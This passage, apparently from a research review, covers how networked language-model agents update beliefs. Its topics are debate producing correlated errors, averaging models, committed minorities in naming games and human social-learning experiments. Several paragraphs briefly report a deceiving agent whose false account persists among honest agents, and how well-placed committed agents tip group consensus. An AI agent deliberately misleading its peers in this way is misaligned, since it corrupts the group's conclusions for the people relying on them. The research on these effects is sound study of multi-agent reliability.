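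Debate can also make agents' errors more alike, which accuracy alone does not show. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three agents that debated with three that reflected on their answers for the same number of rounds. Debate consistently increased the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. After twelve rounds, the three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the agents that reflected.

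The usual formula for voters who all have the same correlation ρ with one another shows what this means. The number of independent voters that n such voters are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

By this formula, the correlation between any two agents being right was about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. Even after reflection alone, the agents were far from independent, possibly because they had learned from similar data. After debate, agreement among all three agents was hardly better evidence than one agent's answer.

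In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), about three quarters of the debates went beyond one round, and these contained most of the failures. This does not show that long debates are harmful, because agents settle easy questions quickly and argue longer over hard ones. Long debates would therefore fail more often even if every extra round helped.

Rounds of communication can do more harm when one agent is misleading the others. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false account after the deceiver had left. In an averaging network, new honest data would eventually outweigh the deceiver's lingering influence, but a team that collects no new data can't correct itself this way.

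### Do language models average?

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested DeGroot's rule directly. They had twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and told each agent to give 60 or 80 per cent of the weight to its own previous opinion and divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A second model scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for".

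The agents usually came to agree, but not on the centrality-weighted average of their starting opinions. When Yazici and colleagues used that average to predict whether a group would end up for, neutral or against, they were right 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The topic mattered more than the average did. Groups that started strongly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, whereas groups that started against it tended to stay against it. Groups discussing veganism showed the opposite bias.

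Averaging did predict how quickly disagreement disappeared. In theory, the time it takes to halve is

ln 2 / ( −ln |λ₂| )

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of combination weights. With |λ₂| = 0.9, for example, this is between six and seven rounds. The measured times closely followed the formula. So the network's structure predicted how fast the agents agreed, but not what they agreed on.

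Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured single updates to find out why. The study put eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, in a position where they had already stated a probability for some claim. It then showed them another agent's probability and recorded their new one. If x is the model's first probability, y the other agent's and x′ the new one, the weight on the other agent is

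(x′ − x) / (y − x)

If a model averages its opinion with another agent's, its new opinion must lie between the two. A model at 0.35 that hears from an agent at 0.65, for example, should end up somewhere between those values. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 per cent of updates fell outside the range of the two opinions. Part of this was drift that occurred even without another opinion, and allowing for it left 4 to 38 per cent. When the two opinions were at least 0.3 apart, the model moved away from the other agent in 5 to 24 per cent of cases, which no positive combination weight can produce.

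Small drifts add up when agents talk repeatedly. In groups of twelve with no misleading members, agents running a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen ended up assigning false claims an average probability of 0.73. The average was 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the network moved these averages by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved them by up to 0.82. The groups discussed only two false claims, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the figures may not apply widely. Still, the results show that a group whose members share a bias can come to believe a false claim even when no one is trying to mislead them.

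Wording changed the outcome too. Dhayalkar used the measured updates to simulate 10,000 agents and varied only how the agents phrased their opinions. For Qwen-7B, the final average over true, false and uncertain claims was 0.76 with neutral wording and 0.48 with assertive wording. Assertive wording lowered the final average for seven of the eight models. Greater persuasiveness alone doesn't explain this drop, because the messages argued in both directions. In the theory, two messages with the same probability always have the same effect, however they are worded.

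Dhayalkar concludes that the choice of network hardly matters, based on a comparison of how well connected whole networks were. The study did not compare an attacker at the centre with the same attacker at the edge, so its conclusion need not contradict the results on central attackers. If every agent has the same bias, the group will drift in much the same direction however its members are linked. An attacker's position can still matter because the attacker differs from everyone else.

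The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an alternative to plain averaging, fitted the agents' beliefs recorded by Abedini and colleagues very well, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98. R² measures how much of the variation a model accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it. When they fitted the model only to rounds 0 to 7, it predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that the same model fit much less well, with an R² of only 0.30 to 0.37. Much of the difference may be because they predicted changes in belief, while Abedini and colleagues predicted the beliefs themselves, which is easy when beliefs change little from one round to the next. Abedini and colleagues also told their agents how stubborn to be, and the agents' beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so the last three rounds were relatively easy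 to predict.

In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, three copies of a model sat in a one-way ring and diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms. The group's confidence in the right diagnosis sometimes rose above what any agent had at the start, which neither DeGroot's model nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows. They therefore added a hidden anchor bᵢ, an internal belief that keeps pulling agent i whatever its neighbour j says:

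xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α · (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + βᵢ · (bᵢ − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is the agent's stated belief, α the strength of its neighbour's pull and βᵢ the strength of the anchor's. Adding the anchor raised R² to between 0.61 and 0.86, but extra adjustable numbers never worsen a model's fit to the data used for fitting. Runs that the researchers did not use for fitting are a better test. On those runs, the anchor clearly helped for Llama-3.1-70B, with an R² of 0.44 compared with about 0.05 for the simpler models. It made little difference for Qwen3-32B and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b, so no single rule described all three language models.

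A group's level of consensus may be easier to predict than its members' individual beliefs. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical statements over ten rounds. A fitted model that used only an agent's current belief and the overall mix of beliefs in the network closely reproduced the level of consensus. In groups that combined different models, knowing which model each agent was running helped predict individual beliefs. Mixing in models with specialist training changed the level of consensus considerably, while giving agents different role labels hardly affected it.

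### How large must a committed minority be?

Some experiments test how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an agreement. They often use the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each chooses a name for something. Both gain if they choose the same name and lose if they don't. Once the agents have gradually settled on a shared name, the researchers add a committed minority that always uses another. Neither name is correct, so these experiments measure how hard it is to change a group's habits, not to deceive it about facts.

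Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that the proportion of committed agents needed to replace the name a population had agreed on ranged from 2 per cent for Llama-3-70B to 67 per cent for Llama-2-70B. The models preferred some names to others, and replacing a preferred name took more committed agents. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less preferred name without any committed agents.

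In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used networks to limit which agents could meet. They recorded how four models chose between two names after every possible recent history, then simulated 10,000 agents that followed these choices. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median committed minority needed was 3 per cent when its members were the best-connected agents, 16 per cent when they were chosen at random and 35 per cent when they were the least connected.

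These very different figures correspond to nearly the same share of the links. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had about 55 links each, against a network average of 8.6, so they held about 16 per cent of all link ends. The least-connected 35 per cent had little more than four links each, so they held 16 to 17 per cent. A random 16 per cent of agents would also hold 16 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the medians combine many models and pairs of names, but it suggests that the committed agents' share of links mattered much more than their number, just as centrality does in the theory.

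Passaro and colleagues also found that a network with few links per agent can be easier to overturn than a fully linked one. To replace the name that GPT-4o preferred, random committed agents had to make up 12 per cent of a network with four links per agent, compared with 17 per cent of a fully linked one. Llama-3.1-70B showed the opposite pattern, with 31 per cent needed in the network with four links per agent and 24 per cent in the fully linked one.

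Committed agents had much less effect when the question was whether a claim was true. In Dhayalkar's simulations, up to 10 per cent of the agents always gave the truth a probability of 0.95, and the whole population's average moved by at most 0.15 over 30 rounds. If all the other agents had started at 0.5 and moved halfway towards a randomly chosen neighbour in each round, with 10 per cent committed, their gap to 0.95 would have shrunk by 5 per cent a round. They would have reached about 0.85 after 30 rounds. The simulated agents often ended up disagreeing more instead of moving towards the committed ones. The models' own biases thus made them resist a minority that was right.

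People have faced committed minorities in similar games. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with ten groups that had each settled on a name. Computer-controlled players, making up 15 to 35 per cent of a group, then promoted a different one. Passaro and colleagues put the tipping point at about 25 per cent, whereas plain averaging has no tipping point.

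### How people learn from one another

Researchers have also tested whether people average or reason as Bayesians. In 2020 Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri reported two experiments, with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 university students in Mexico City. They placed participants in networks of seven and gave each person one private clue about which of two states was true. The clue was right with probability 5/7. Everyone then guessed the state repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' previous guesses each time.

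A Bayesian would work out what each neighbour's guesses reveal about the clues behind them, while a person who averages only counts the guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that about 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students behaved as Bayesians, and that averaging described the others better. No participant was trying to mislead the others, but the results suggest that theories built on averaging fit some populations much better than others.

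These participants could show only a guess, not how sure they were, so averaging amounted to following the majority. Suppose three people are all linked to one another and each has one other neighbour. If all three start with a wrong clue, each sees three wrong guesses, including their own, and at most one right guess, so they will stay wrong forever, even if everyone else finds the truth. The chance that all three start with wrong clues is (2/7)³, or about 2 per cent. If one of the three deliberately guesses wrong every time, only the other two need wrong clues, and the chance rises to (2/7)², or about 8 per cent.

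Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied central individuals. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them, in groups of 40, to estimate numbers. Participants gave an initial estimate, then revised it twice after seeing their neighbours' estimates. In some groups everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in others one person was at the centre.

When everyone was equally connected, the group's average estimate became more accurate. If people had averaged their estimates with equal influence, the group's average would not have changed. It improved because people whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less, which gave them more influence over the rest. This is also evidence that people with good private information are harder to sway.

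In the centralised groups, estimates moved towards the central person's. This helped when that person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and hurt when it was on the other side. If the right answer is 100 and the group's average is 80, a central person who says 95 will improve the average, and one who says 60 will make it worse. The central people in this experiment were ordinary participants doing their best, so the harm they did came from honest errors.

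In 2019, Stewart and co-authors tested deliberate influence in voting games with 2,520 people. Two equally large parties competed, and each player could see only some of the other players' voting intentions. Players earned most if their own party won, less if the other party won, and least if neither won a large enough majority. This gave them a reason to switch sides when their own party seemed to be losing.

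The pattern of links could favour one party even though the parties were the same size and every player had equal influence. It did so by making many members of the other party believe they were losing, while others in that party saw more allies than they needed. The mathematical analysis also showed that a few "zealots", accounts that never change their vote, could produce the same bias if placed strategically. As in the naming game, neither side was right, but the players were misled about how everyone else intended to vote.
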